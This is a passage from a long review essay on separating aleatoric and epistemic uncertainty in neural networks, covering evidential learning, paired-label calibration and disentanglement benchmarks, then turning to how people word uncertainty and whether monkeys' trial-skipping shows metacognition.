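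Setting λ to 1/N would fix the problem for a coin. Bengs and colleagues consider a λ that shrinks with the sample size, but object that someone outside the learner would then control its uncertainty. In practice, a single N also can't be right for every input to a network, because a million training images may include thousands that resemble one input and none that resemble another. The engineer would need to know how much of the data bears on each input, which is roughly what the network's output was supposed to indicate.

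In *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) ask whether any loss function could do for second-order distributions what proper scoring rules do for ordinary forecasts. Under a proper scoring rule, a learner expects its best score when it reports its actual belief. The rule is *strictly* proper if every other report has a worse expected score.

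No scoring rule can be strictly proper if its loss compares the reported distribution with one label at a time. Suppose one forecaster's belief about a coin's probability of heads is Beta(2,2) and another's is Beta(101,101). Both give the next toss a 50% chance of heads, so any given report has the same expected loss for both. If reporting Beta(2,2) is the best choice for the first forecaster, it is also best for the second, who would do better by misreporting her belief.

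Their own theorem uses a longer argument and covers two broad families of losses, one of which includes the loss that Amini and colleagues use for regression. They acknowledge that the families do not quite cover every possible loss. One part of the theorem seems too strong, because it rules out even losses that meet only the weak condition that an honest report never has a higher expected loss than a dishonest one. With two classes, the squared error of the average forecast meets this condition, but it doesn't help because it ignores the spread around that average.

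### What happens as the data grow

Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, compared the uncertainty that evidential networks output with an explicit target. They created a data source in which the chance of a positive label varies smoothly with the input, between 0.5 and 0.9. They drew 100 training sets from it, trained an ordinary network on each, and measured how much the 100 predictions varied at each input. This spread was the target that an evidential network trained on one set should ideally output.

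The network's distribution didn't match the reference with 100, 500 or 1,000 training examples. Without a penalty, it collapsed almost to a spike. Adding a penalty widened it, but it still differed substantially from the reference, especially where there were no training data. The mismatch remained when the researchers varied λ between 0 and 0.5. They describe the penalty as setting an "uncertainty budget" for the training examples, with a total that depends on λ and not on how much the network has left to learn.

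They also tested losses that average the second-order distribution into a single forecast before comparing it with the label. Such a loss is identical for (2,2) and (101,101) because both average to the same forecast. When they trained 40 networks on the same 1,000 examples from different starting weights, the parameters varied widely from run to run. Adding a penalty reduced the variation.

Regression has the same problem. The network that predicted 20 degrees with aleatoric variance 4 and epistemic variance 1 could have output ν = 1, α = 3 and β = 5 instead. Both variances would then be 2.5, but the predicted distribution for the next temperature would be identical, so no single measurement could be evidence for one split over the other. The penalty that Amini and colleagues use grows with ν, so it favors the second split however many measurements there are.

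The reference that Jürgens and colleagues use for epistemic uncertainty depends on the architecture, the loss and the training procedure. They don't present it as the only correct one, and a Bayesian might choose a different target. Their result is still informative, because an output that barely changes with the amount of data would be a poor match for any reasonable target.

Shen and colleagues show that this happens with real images too. They prove that several evidential methods with apparently different justifications have equivalent objectives. In the ideal case, all of these methods train the parameter for each class toward the same fixed target, 1 plus the class's true probability divided by λ, regardless of the number of examples. When the researchers trained networks on increasing amounts of data, accuracy improved but the mutual information stayed almost constant. The aleatoric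 estimate changed with λ, although the noise in the labels was the same.

Evidential networks can nevertheless be good at flagging unfamiliar inputs. Shen and colleagues explain this by comparing them with a detector built for that purpose, which learns to give familiar inputs a high total score and others a low one. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, smaller values of λ always improved detection. A smaller λ raises the target score for familiar images, which separates them more from the rest. Jürgens and colleagues similarly defend the method by arguing that detecting unfamiliar inputs requires only that the scores rank inputs correctly. An engineer who uses the score to decide which images a person should check may not need to care that its absolute size is arbitrary.

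One attempted fix tries to supply the missing count directly by estimating how densely the training data cover the region around an input, then multiplying this density by the number of training examples. In tests by Shen and colleagues, it had no clear advantage over simpler evidential methods, and the density estimates could fail even on moderately complex inputs.

Their solution is to train many ordinary networks on random subsets of the data, then train one evidential network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. The uncertainty now falls as data accumulate, and the method was among the best at detecting unfamiliar images and at identifying its own likely mistakes. However, having to train the other networks first removes much of the saving in computation. The output now has a clear target, which is how much those other networks disagree. If training gives the output its meaning,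 it is an odd kind of self-report, because it describes disagreement among other networks.

### Two labels for the same input

Bengs and colleagues argue that learning a second-order distribution from data would require a sample of true probabilities, which "cannot exist even in principle" because each input has only one true probability. They conclude that a learner has to start with a prior. But a network treats many inputs alike even though their true probabilities can differ, and a second label for each input reveals those differences.

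Suppose two bags hold coins that all look the same to a network. Every coin in the first bag is fair. In the second bag, half the coins have two heads and half have two tails. Tossing each coin once produces about half heads from either bag, so no amount of such data can distinguish the bags. Tossing each coin twice can distinguish them, because about a quarter of the coins in the first bag give two heads, while half of those in the second bag do.

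Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) build a training method on this idea in *Experts Don't Cheat*. The network predicts two independent labels for the same input, and it can "cheat" by using the first when it predicts the second. With the first bag, cheating doesn't help, because the right forecast for the second toss is 50% either way. With the second bag, the network should move from 50% to certainty when given the first toss. A larger improvement in the forecast means the network had less information about the coin beforehand.

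Write p̂(y) for the network's forecast of label y and p̂(y, y) for its forecast that both labels will be y. If the pair forecasts are calibrated, then

average of (p(y | x) − p̂(y))² = p̂(y, y) − p̂(y)²

where p(y | x) is the true probability and the average runs over all inputs that receive the same pair forecast. The proof is short. Within that group, y comes up twice as often as the average of p(y | x)², and p̂(y) is the average of p(y | x). Their difference is the variance of the true probabilities, which is also the average squared gap between the forecast and the truth. For the fair coins it is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, and for the second bag it is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25.

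This is consistent with the impossibility result, which applies to losses computed from one label at a time. The forecasters with beliefs Beta(2,2) and Beta(101,101) agree on the chance of heads in one toss but not on the chance of two heads in a row. The result of two tosses is observable, so an ordinary proper scoring rule can reward the right forecast for it.

The result also limits how often the network can be badly wrong. If the difference is 0.01, Chebyshev's inequality implies that the true probability differs from the forecast by 0.3 or more for at most about 11% of the inputs in the group. Johnson and colleagues use the guarantee to construct confidence intervals of this general kind. They report that the method outperformed existing techniques on ambiguous images, a synthetic language task and navigation with incomplete information.

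*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) extends this approach. A second-order prediction is higher-order calibrated if it matches the actual spread of true probabilities across all the inputs that receive it. Two labels per input are enough to estimate the variance of that spread, and each further label gives more information about its shape. If calibration is perfect, the aleatoric estimate equals the average real noise over those inputs, with no assumptions about the data source. The test also works on existing ensembles and Bayesian networks.

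Paired labels can even reveal ignorance caused by a model class that is too small, as with the learner that failed to learn that the machine alternates heads and tails. If someone could run the machine twice from each state, the two results would always match, and the difference would stay at 0.25 until the learner learned the pattern.

All of this requires a second label, which researchers can get for a photograph by asking another annotator, but most documents have only one continuation. The labels must also be independent given the network's input. If two annotators look at a sharp photograph while the network gets a blurred copy, their agreement will make the network's uncertainty look epistemic, even though the information needed to reduce it isn't in the input. Calibration on one kind of input also doesn't guarantee calibration on another, so the problem of the cat among the digits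 remains.

The guarantee is an average over a group, so a network can satisfy it while distinguishing little within that group. A network that gives every coin in both bags the same forecast could be perfectly calibrated, with a difference of 0.125 for every coin. A network with a better camera, one that showed the faces of each coin, would have a difference of zero for the same coins. The difference therefore depends on what each network can distinguish, as the tracking reading requires, even though both networks learned to output it entirely from coins and tosses.

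## Tests of whether the estimates measure different things

Few inputs are labeled a second time, so most tests of the two scores are less direct. Researchers check whether the epistemic score rises on inputs unlike the training data and falls as training data are added, and whether the aleatoric score is high for images that people label differently. They also check whether the aleatoric score is poor at detecting unfamiliar inputs and the epistemic score is poor at predicting disagreement between labelers. For example, a network trained on thousands of blurred photographs may have little left to learn about them, so a new blurred photograph should get a high aleatoric score and a low epistemic score.

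Total uncertainty rises on both unfamiliar and ambiguous inputs, so if each estimate were tested only on its own task, total uncertainty could pass both tests. de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, call this the "Total Uncertainty Trap". They require each estimate to follow its own kind of uncertainty and, where the two kinds are unrelated in the data, not to follow the other.

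### Early tests on small problems

Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori (2022), in *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement*, trained small networks on 1,000 points from a wavy curve whose noise grew from left to right, then tested them beyond the right-hand end of the data. The true noise kept growing there, but ensembles and a variational method called Flipout gave a constant aleatoric estimate. The error is understandable, because the training data did not guarantee that the noise would keep growing, but it shows that an aleatoric estimate for an unfamiliar input is partly a guess.

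Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori also used photographs of faces, each labelled for emotion by ten people. On the five most ambiguous faces, the aleatoric estimates mostly resembled the spread of human labels. The epistemic estimates varied much more from method to method, although the networks had almost the same design, and Flipout's were zero. They attribute the zeros to the way Flipout reduces random variation during training, but they had also disabled the prior, which normally stops the spread of the weights from shrinking to zero. When de Jong and colleagues later used Flipout with a prior, it was one of the better methods at separating the two uncertainties.

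### The ImageNet benchmark

The first large test came from Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*. They took twelve methods that produce a spread of forecasts, including deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and evidential networks, and ran them on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each method they split the entropy in the usual way and computed the rank correlation between the two scores, which is 1 if both put the photographs in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. On ImageNet, the correlations ranged from 0.78 to 0.99. On CIFAR-10, eleven of the twelve were at least 0.93. (ICLR Blogposts gives the range as 0.8 to 0.999.)

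To test for unfamiliar inputs, they mixed ordinary ImageNet photographs with an equal number of digitally corrupted ones, which lowered accuracy by 27%. The epistemic score should have been better at detecting the corrupted photographs, but the aleatoric score almost always did better. They also tested the opposite case, where the aleatoric score should have done better, using photographs labeled by several annotators. There, the epistemic score tracked the annotators' disagreement notably well.

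Corrupting a photograph can remove information and make it more ambiguous, so corruption does not test ignorance alone. Mucsányi and colleagues limited this problem by keeping the corruption mild enough to treat the original human labels as still valid. An ICLR Blogposts article suggests a simpler reason for the aleatoric score's success: networks spread their probabilities more evenly over the classes on unfamiliar photographs, which raises the average entropy.

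Some correlation between epistemic and aleatoric estimates is unavoidable, because ambiguous photographs are scarce in ImageNet. Networks train on fewer of them and so should have higher epistemic uncertainty about them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated the size of this effect by correlating annotators' disagreement with the methods' epistemic scores. The correlation was at most 0.45, and they concluded that the formulas are responsible for correlations above 0.78.

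This estimate is less reliable than it looks. A handful of annotators gives only a rough measure of ambiguity, with many ties, which lowers any correlation with it. The figure can also be read as a failure, because an epistemic score at 0.45 tracks annotators' disagreement about as well as most methods' best-performing scores on the aleatoric task, which reached only 0.37 to 0.46.

Mucsányi and colleagues suspect that the scores move together because both come from the same network outputs, and a small calculation supports this. Networks usually compute log-odds first and then convert them to probabilities. Suppose two ensemble members differ by the same amount in log-odds on every photograph. They might give "cat" 73% and 27% on a hard photograph, and 99.3% and 95.3% on an easy one. The aleatoric score falls from 0.84 bits on the hard photograph to 0.17 on the easy one, and the epistemic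 score falls from 0.16 to 0.013, although the gap in log-odds is the same.

Scores from different parts of the computation were less correlated with each other. The Mahalanobis method measures how far a photograph's features, as computed by the network's layers, lie from those typical of the training classes. It was the best detector of corrupted photographs and was uncorrelated with annotators' disagreement. Its rank correlation with the entropy of an ordinary network's predictions was only 0.15. However, its training had included photographs with the same level of damage, and its advantage disappeared when the damage was one level worse. It may have learned to recognize that damage rather than to detect what the classifier has failed to learn.

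### Changing one uncertainty at a time

Even two perfect scores would be correlated if the most ambiguous photographs also had the highest epistemic uncertainty, so a high correlation doesn't prove that the scores have failed. De Jong and colleagues therefore change one kind of uncertainty while trying to hold the other fixed. They vary epistemic uncertainty by training on between 1% and 100% of the data, and aleatoric uncertainty by shuffling a growing share of the training labels. They use the resulting loss of accuracy as a stand-in for the true uncertainty, which nobody can observe.

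Across four datasets and four methods, the scores usually followed their own kind of uncertainty when the researchers used the entropy formula, but no method kept them fully apart. An alternative that works with variances did worse in fifteen of the sixteen comparisons. The February 2026 version of the paper also includes an ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet. The table gives the size of each score's correlation with the loss of accuracy:

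| Score | Amount of training data varied | Share of shuffled labels varied |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | 0.974 (ideal: 1) | 0.015 (ideal: 0) |
| Aleatoric | 0.947 (ideal: 0) | 0.999 (ideal: 1) |

The epistemic row is the best support for the tracking reading in these studies. With the difficulty of the task held fixed, the epistemic score changed with how much the ensemble had learned, and it hardly changed when the labels got noisier.

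But these correlations are between averages over a whole dataset, at a few settings, whereas the ImageNet benchmark compared individual photographs. A score can therefore pass one test and fail the other. Suppose every photograph's epistemic score is half its aleatoric score with little training data and a tenth of it with a lot. The average epistemic score then falls as data are added, but both scores always rank the photographs in the same order. The epistemic score is thus no better than the aleatoric one for finding the photographs with the most epistemic uncertainty. De Jong and colleagues accept that success on a whole dataset may not carry over to single inputs.

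The aleatoric score has a clearer problem, because in two studies it changed a good deal with the amount of training data even though the noise in the labels stayed the same. On CIFAR-10, de Jong and colleagues found that the score usually rose as they added data. Mucsányi and colleagues found that it fell for most methods, for example from 0.235 to 0.084 for a deep ensemble when they increased the training set from 10% of the data to all of it. The length of training may explain the difference, because de Jong and colleagues made proportionally more passes over smaller training sets, and a network that sees a few images many times tends to become very confident.

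Separation was worst when the ensemble members shared pretraining. De Jong and colleagues made three copies of a network pretrained on ImageNet and trained each further on CIFAR-10. The copies hardly disagreed, and each score's correlation with the wrong kind of uncertainty was above 0.9. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that shared training removes disagreement among language models, which may explain this result. Shared pretraining may also have affected the ImageNet benchmark, which started from a pretrained network. But the scores were even more strongly correlated in the benchmark's CIFAR-10 results, which pretraining can't explain because those networks were trained from scratch.

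### Results from 2025 and 2026

High correlations also appear outside image datasets. The 2025 paper *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* found that its epistemic and aleatoric estimates were typically highly correlated, with a rank correlation that reached 0.91 for one Bayesian network. The estimates came from methods chosen to be distinct, so using two methods doesn't guarantee separation. The estimates could still measure different things, because the places where fires are hardest to predict may also have the least informative records.

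Other researchers report low correlations between the two scores for methods designed to keep them separate. *HybridFlow* (2025) reports a rank correlation of 0.149 for numerical predictions, and *Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.048 for tracking objects in video. A low correlation is weak evidence on its own, because a random number would also be uncorrelated with the aleatoric score. The video paper also reports that its aleatoric score was higher where the detector located objects badly, and that its epistemic score fell from 0.57 for the smallest version of the detector to 0.24 for the largest. This fall fits the part of the origin reading in which uncertainty comes from limited capacity.

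The newer studies confirm that the standard scores often overlap, but they weaken the claim that the overlap is inevitable. The standard for judging the scores has also changed. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) states that the correct criterion is de Jong and colleagues' requirement that neither score respond to the other's uncertainty. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and Seiler (2026) built 13 partly artificial datasets for which the ideal Bayesian posterior is known, so researchers can compare a score directly with the right answer instead of using accuracy or human labels as substitutes.

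### Errors that every member shares

All the scores that rely on disagreement miss errors that the networks share. Suppose a narrow band of detector readings always comes from electrons, but the networks are too small to separate it from neighboring readings that come from protons. Three members of an ensemble might give readings in the band a 50%, 60% and 70% chance of being an electron, when the true chance is 100%.

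The members' average squared distance from the truth is 0.167. Of this, 0.160 is the squared distance between their average forecast and the truth, which statisticians call squared *bias*, and 0.007 is the variance among the members. The epistemic score measures only the variance, about 4% of the total. The aleatoric score is 0.233, although the readings in this band have no noise.

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue that when a method fails to account for bias, it generally overestimates aleatoric uncertainty and underestimates epistemic uncertainty. They add that existing methods capture only some sources of variance. For instance, comparing networks with different starting weights leaves out how the forecasts would differ if the training data had been different.

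The error may also not show up in either score. If the training set consistently labels a certain kind of electron as a proton, every ensemble member will learn to predict "proton" for it with high confidence. Both scores will then be close to zero, and adding members won't reveal the error.

*Can we trust our models?* (2026) replies that this doesn't make such estimates worthless. It proves that if a second-order predictor is properly calibrated, its spread cannot encode bias. Jiménez and colleagues conclude that bias prevents anyone from estimating epistemic uncertainty globally, but the reply argues that we can still trust a calibrated predictor locally. This seems right, but someone has to establish the calibration first, and the ensemble's agreement can't establish it, since the three networks above agree fairly well about the electrons and are badly wrong.

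In practice, uncertainty scores often rise where the bias is large. On ImageNet, Mucsányi and colleagues found a rank correlation of at least 0.8 between the two for most methods. Hard photographs probably raise both. As the photographs became more corrupted, the correlation weakened on ImageNet but grew stronger on CIFAR-10. A warning would be most useful on heavily corrupted photographs.

### Ambiguous questions for language models

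Researchers usually test a language model's aleatoric score on ambiguous questions such as "Who won the championship in 2024?" A common method is to generate several clarified versions of the question, have the model answer each one, and measure how much the answers vary between versions. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) argues that answers can be a redundant or misleading sign of ambiguity.

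When asked about sunset in Cambridge, a model that doesn't know the sunset times may guess differently for England and Massachusetts, which raises the aleatoric score. "Do people in Cambridge speak English?" is just as ambiguous, but the answer is the same for both cities, so the score can miss the ambiguity. The paper instead measures uncertainty from the plausible interpretations, without generating answers. It reports that this detects ambiguity better and is less affected by what the model doesn't know.

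Uncertainty scores can also miss ambiguity when a model always chooses the same interpretation. If a model always assumes that the user means Cambridge in England, its answers agree with one another and it assigns them high probability, so uncertainty scores based on agreement or probability will be low. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that ambiguous questions got lower uncertainty scores than questions the models answered wrongly, and that the models almost never asked for clarification. For some models, the confidence they stated in words was a better guide.

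*Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) reports more success. Its method divides the aleatoric score among the phrases of a question, and the total separated ambiguous from clear questions better than the methods it was compared with on two standard test sets. But this only tests whether the score detects ambiguity, and a score that mixes aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty might do that too. There is evidence that common scores do mix them. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that adding information about whether a question is ambiguous makes uncertainty scores better at predicting errors, which it attributes to the scores combining both kinds of uncertainty.

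### Poor approximation or a poor distinction

Gruber and colleagues show that, even for a simple linear model, the width of a prediction interval (a range that should contain the next outcome) is not the sum of an aleatoric part and an epistemic part. ICLR Blogposts uses this result to answer a possible defense of the distinction, that the failures described above come from crude approximations and two exact scores would separate.

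This answer proves less than it seems to, because widths scale with the square root of the variance. Suppose a physicist estimates a quantity by averaging ten measurements, each with a noise variance of 1, and assumes nothing about the quantity beforehand. Her prediction for the next measurement has a variance of 1 from noise and 0.1 from uncertainty about the quantity's true value. The total variance is 1.1, but the total width is less than the sum of the widths from each source.

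The two are connected in the example, however. If the noise variance is 4, the epistemic variance rises to 0.4 because she learns less from each measurement, so even a perfect estimate of epistemic variance would rise with the noise. The mutual information is 0.069 bits at both noise levels, so whether the two parts are independent here depends on which formula she uses. This may be one reason why the entropy formula usually did better than the variance method in de Jong and colleagues' experiments.

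Approximation error doesn't fully explain why the aleatoric score depends on the amount of data, because the fair coin's aleatoric variance also changed under exact Bayesian updating. A learner who doesn't know the coin's bias doesn't know how noisy its tosses are, and more accurate computation doesn't remove that uncertainty.

The defenders have a better case for the epistemic score. It separated well in the ensemble that learned ImageNet from scratch and badly in the ensemble of near-copies, as one would expect if poor approximation were the problem. The low correlations between some pairs of scores also suggest that the two uncertainties can be told apart. But even a perfect approximation of the posterior would miss errors that come from the model class or from wrong labels.

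The tracking reading therefore has to be judged separately for each estimator. It fails for the ensemble of near-copies, whose epistemic score followed label noise almost perfectly. For the many methods whose two scores rank photographs in nearly the same order, there is little reason to think that the epistemic score tracks the network's ignorance about particular photographs rather than their difficulty. The reading holds on average for the ImageNet ensemble trained from scratch, whose score fell as training photographs were added, which shows that the score is sensitive to how much the ensemble has learned. But a score that represented only how well the training photographs determine the right label would also have fallen, so the result does not support the content reading.

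## Evidence from people and animals

Psychologists face a similar problem with people and monkeys. Both become less confident when they know less, but this doesn't show that their confidence represents their own state of knowledge. Unlike monkeys, people can describe their uncertainty, so researchers have looked for clues in the words they choose.

### "90% sure" and "a 90% chance"

In *Variants of Uncertainty*, Kahneman and Tversky (1982) separated internal uncertainty, which people attribute to their own minds (such as whether they answered a trivia question correctly), from external uncertainty, which they attribute to the world (such as whether the home team will win). They suggested, without offering data, that wording could reveal the difference, because some cases call for "the probability is" and others for "my probability is".

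Fox and Ülkümen (2011), in *Distinguishing Two Dimensions of Uncertainty*, call uncertainty epistemic if people attribute it to missing knowledge about a single case, and aleatory if they attribute it to chance across a class of similar cases. Before the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound, President Obama didn't know whether bin Laden was there, and this uncertainty was epistemic. He also didn't know whether the raid would succeed, which was partly aleatory uncertainty because equipment and soldiers perform differently on different nights.

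Their chapter reviews earlier experiments, one of which suggests that children aged four to six already distinguish epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. The children placed trays under colored doors to catch a block that would be either orange or green. When nobody had drawn the block yet, most children put a tray under each door. When the experimenter had drawn it but was hiding it, most put out one tray and guessed.

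Epistemic uncertainty is not the same as uncertainty about oneself. Ülkümen, Fox and Malle (2016), in *Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty*, describe the two distinctions as logically independent and give examples of all four combinations:

| | Epistemic | Aleatory |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | "I'm 90% sure the capital of Turkey is Ankara" | "There's a 90% chance I got Turkey's capital right" |
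| External | "I'm 80% sure Aaron will finish on time" | "There's an 80% chance Aaron will finish on time" |

Of the four remarks, only the one about getting the capital right is explicitly about the speaker's own performance, yet it counts as aleatory. She may have based it on how often she is right when she feels this confident.

Ülkümen and colleagues predicted that people would use words like "sure" for epistemic uncertainty and words like "chance" for aleatory uncertainty. They tested this on 965 statements from two years of the *New York Times*. Speakers used "chance", "likely" or "probability" in 71% of statements about the future, but in about 45% of those about the past or present, which are easier to regard as knowable. They used "sure", "confident" or "certain" in 62% of statements where coders judged that the uncertainty came from the speaker's own lack of knowledge, compared with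 27% where it seemed to come from the outside world.

The preference was weaker in the laboratory. Ülkümen and colleagues asked 154 students which wording sounded more natural for various events, and separately how knowable and random each event was. Students were about three percentage points more likely to choose "sure" for each extra point they gave an event for knowability on a seven-point scale, and about two percentage points less likely for each extra point for randomness. They also preferred "sure" for events they thought probable and for events in their own lives.

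Listeners notice the difference too. When 128 students read pairs of statements that gave the same percentage, they tended to match "sure" with a feeling of knowing or personal control, and "chance" with frequencies or outside causes. Of these students, 105 always assigned paired explanations to different speakers. On average, 7.8 of their 10 matches were as predicted, compared with the 5 expected from guessing.

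The wording can also change which evidence people use. In another experiment, 299 students judged whether a friend called Tom had worn a cap to a lecture the day before. They knew how strong their impression of the cap was and how often Tom wore one. Those who completed "I am __% sure" relied more on the impression, and those who completed "there is a __% chance" relied more on Tom's habits. These two effects explained only about 3% and 4% of the variation in answers, but they suggest that the choice of words is more than a convention.

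None of this tests whether "sure" makes a statement about the speaker. Fox and Ülkümen (2017) come closer in *Comment on Løhre & Teigen (2016)*, a reply to two psychologists who had compared phrases such as "I am certain" and "it is certain". They asked 192 people to rate eight sentences that all put the probability of rain tomorrow at 80%. Changing "it is" or "there is" to a phrase such as "I am" or "I think" made a sentence sound more like personal opinion, by about one point on a four-point scale. Changing "chance" to "sure" had no significant overall effect on those ratings. It did make the speaker seem to think more about the current signs of rain and less about how often such signs are right, but only by 0.13 points on another four-point scale.

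People choose the wording that accompanies a machine's score. They could caption the same 80% from the particle classifier "80% sure this is an electron" or "80% chance of an electron". If readers react as the students did, they will imagine different reasoning behind the two captions, although the software did the same calculation. The name "model uncertainty" may mislead in a similar way. Even a person who says "I'm 90% sure it's Ankara" may be expressing a view about Turkey and not reporting on herself, so first-person wording would not show that a machine's score is about the machine itself.

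### Monkeys that skip hard trials

Animals can't describe their uncertainty, so researchers give them a way to act on it. In a typical opt-out task, a macaque judges whether a pattern on a screen is sparse or dense. It gets a reward if it is right and has to wait if it is wrong. It can also press a third symbol to skip to the next trial. Most macaques skip more often as the patterns get harder to tell apart. People do much the same, and say they skipped because they felt uncertain. Many researchers have concluded that the monkeys are also aware of their uncertainty.

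Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, think this conclusion is too hasty. In human psychology, metacognition means thought *about* thought, and a process can monitor or control another without being about it. For example, the brain's attention system continually checks what people perceive outside the focus of attention and picks out whatever seems most relevant. The system monitors the output of perception, but nobody calls this metacognition, because it assesses the thing perceived, such as a sudden movement to the left.

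They propose that the monkeys estimate risk. A macaque imagines choosing "dense", expects a poor chance of a reward, and finds the prospect unpleasant, which makes skipping seem better. The estimate is about what will happen if the monkey presses "dense", so the monkey can act on its uncertainty without representing it.

Carruthers and Williams argue that people's explanations don't refute this. Uncertainty itself may have made people skip, without any thought about it at the time. When asked why they skipped, they correctly infer that they were uncertain, because humans are expert at *mindreading*, the psychologists' term for working out mental states from behavior and other clues.

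The risk account may also explain why capuchin monkeys, unlike macaques, rarely used the option to skip. Some researchers had taken this as a sign that macaques have metacognition and capuchins don't. Carruthers and a colleague suggested in 2012 that capuchins might just care less about risk. Suppose a capuchin dislikes the wait after a wrong answer half as much as it likes the reward. A blind guess between two answers is then worth 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 rewards on average, which is better than the 0 it gets for skipping. With six possible answers, a blind guess is worth 1/6 − 5/6 × 0.5 = −0.25, so the capuchin should skip if it has no idea which is right.

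Beran, Perdue, Church and Smith ran such a test in 2016. Carruthers and Williams report that the capuchins did start to skip adaptively when they had to choose among six items. This was a good prediction, but its success doesn't rule out metacognition. An animal that represented its own uncertainty would still have to decide whether to act on it, and it too might skip only when guessing became risky. The result does undermine the use of capuchins as an example of animals that can't monitor uncertainty.

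### Skipping and saying "I'm not confident"

In *Two Concepts of Metacognition*, Carruthers predicted that people who have difficulty representing mental states, as many autistic people do, would skip hard trials as well as anyone else but make less accurate explicit judgments of their own uncertainty. Nicholson, Williams and colleagues (2019), including Carruthers, tested this in *Relationships between implicit and explicit uncertainty monitoring and mindreading*.

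Their participants were 21 autistic adults and 22 others matched for age, sex and IQ. On each of 60 trials, they were asked to pick the longer of two lines or the patch with more dots. They won 10 pence for a right answer, lost 10 pence for a wrong one, and could click an arrow to skip the trial. In a later task, they couldn't skip, and after answering they clicked "yes" or "no" to the question "Are you confident?"

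In both groups, the trials participants skipped were harder than the ones they attempted, and the groups did not differ significantly in how well they chose which to skip. The autistic participants' confidence judgments were less accurate than the other group's, by a moderate-to-large margin. Scores on mindreading tests accounted for about 14% of the variation in the accuracy of confidence judgments, but for less than 1% of the variation in skipping. The correlation between performance on the skipping task and on the confidence task was only 0.12.

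Carruthers and Williams take this as evidence that the animal tasks don't involve metacognition. They argue that if skipping relied on some simple awareness of uncertainty, that awareness should also affect people's explicit judgments, and the two scores should be related.

The near-zero correlation doesn't rule out a moderate one. With 43 participants, a measured correlation of 0.12 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.4. Participants also skipped few trials, about 6% in the autistic group and 13% in the other, or roughly four and eight trials per person. Scores based on so few trials are noisy, and noise makes correlations smaller.

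Another difficulty is that participants could have treated "no" in the confidence task as another way to skip, using the same estimate of risk in both tasks. A "yes" won 10 pence after a right answer and lost 10 pence after a wrong one, while a "no" neither won nor lost anything. If everyone had done this, scores on the two tasks should have been related, apart from noise. The link with mindreading suggests that the question "Are you confident?" prompted at least some people to do something else.

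Nicholson and colleagues argue that adaptive skipping doesn't require people to represent their own uncertainty, but they explicitly don't claim that macaques lack metacognition. The evidence seems to support this limited conclusion.

### Two defenses of animal metacognition

J. David Smith and his colleagues, who ran many of the monkey experiments, had already responded to an earlier version of Carruthers's account. In *Metacognition is prior* (Couchman, Coutinho and colleagues, 2009), they concede that first-order processes, which represent only the world, could explain some of the early findings, but argue that later experiments are harder to explain this way.

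In a 2006 experiment, monkeys received their rewards and waits only after several trials, and not in the order they had earned them. This made it very hard to learn which patterns rarely led to rewards, but the monkeys still skipped trials they found difficult. Couchman and colleagues conclude that the monkeys were responding to their own view of the task and not to learned cues. This is strong evidence against simple habit. But Carruthers also rejects explanations based on habit, and a monkey could estimate its chance of a reward from how clear a pattern looks, without having learned anything about that pattern.

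Couchman and colleagues also cite animals that don't skip. Capuchins readily learned to choose "middle" for patterns between sparse and dense, but almost never used the uncertainty response in a matched task. Pigeons didn't use it either, even when they had good first-order reasons to. Couchman and colleagues reason that if first-order abilities were enough, these animals should have used the response. The 2016 result has since weakened the evidence from capuchins, but not from pigeons.

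Couchman and colleagues' best argument concerns a mechanism that Carruthers himself proposed. He suggested that in some species a "gatekeeper" stops the animal from acting when two competing plans are almost equally strong, and makes it look for more information. Couchman and colleagues reply that this mechanism assesses whether the outputs of first-order cognition can produce a correct response, which they consider metacognition.

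In *Two Concepts of Metacognition*, Carruthers distinguishes *executive* processes, which monitor and control other processes, from *metarepresentational* ones, which represent mental states. A gatekeeper is executive, but it could respond to a close contest between plans without representing them as the animal's own plans. This suggests that the disagreement is partly about which kind of process should be called "metacognition". An executive process alone would not be enough for the content reading.

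The two sides also disagree about whether metacognition evolved before mindreading. Couchman and colleagues argue that it must have, because the first animal to attribute a desire to another would have needed some grasp of its own desires. Carruthers and Williams reply that if metacognition were that old, natural selection should have made humans much better at it. Human metacognition is often inaccurate, develops late in childhood and varies between cultures. Neither argument shows what a monkey represents when it skips a trial.

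Proust (2019), in *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition*, offers a different defense. She defines metacognition as a set of abilities for monitoring and controlling one's own cognitive activity, which need not involve thought about thought. An animal or a small child can do this without representing its mental states *as* mental states, and she calls this procedural metacognition. What she calls conceptual metacognition depends on beliefs about oneself and one's abilities.

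Procedural metacognition relies on how thinking proceeds rather than on its content. When someone tries to remember a name, useful signs include how long an answer takes and how many alternatives come to mind. Fast, easy processing produces a feeling of knowing, and slow or conflicted processing produces a feeling of uncertainty. These feelings guide the decision to answer or give up. The brain learns which signs to trust by comparing confidence with performance, so the feelings become better predictors of success.

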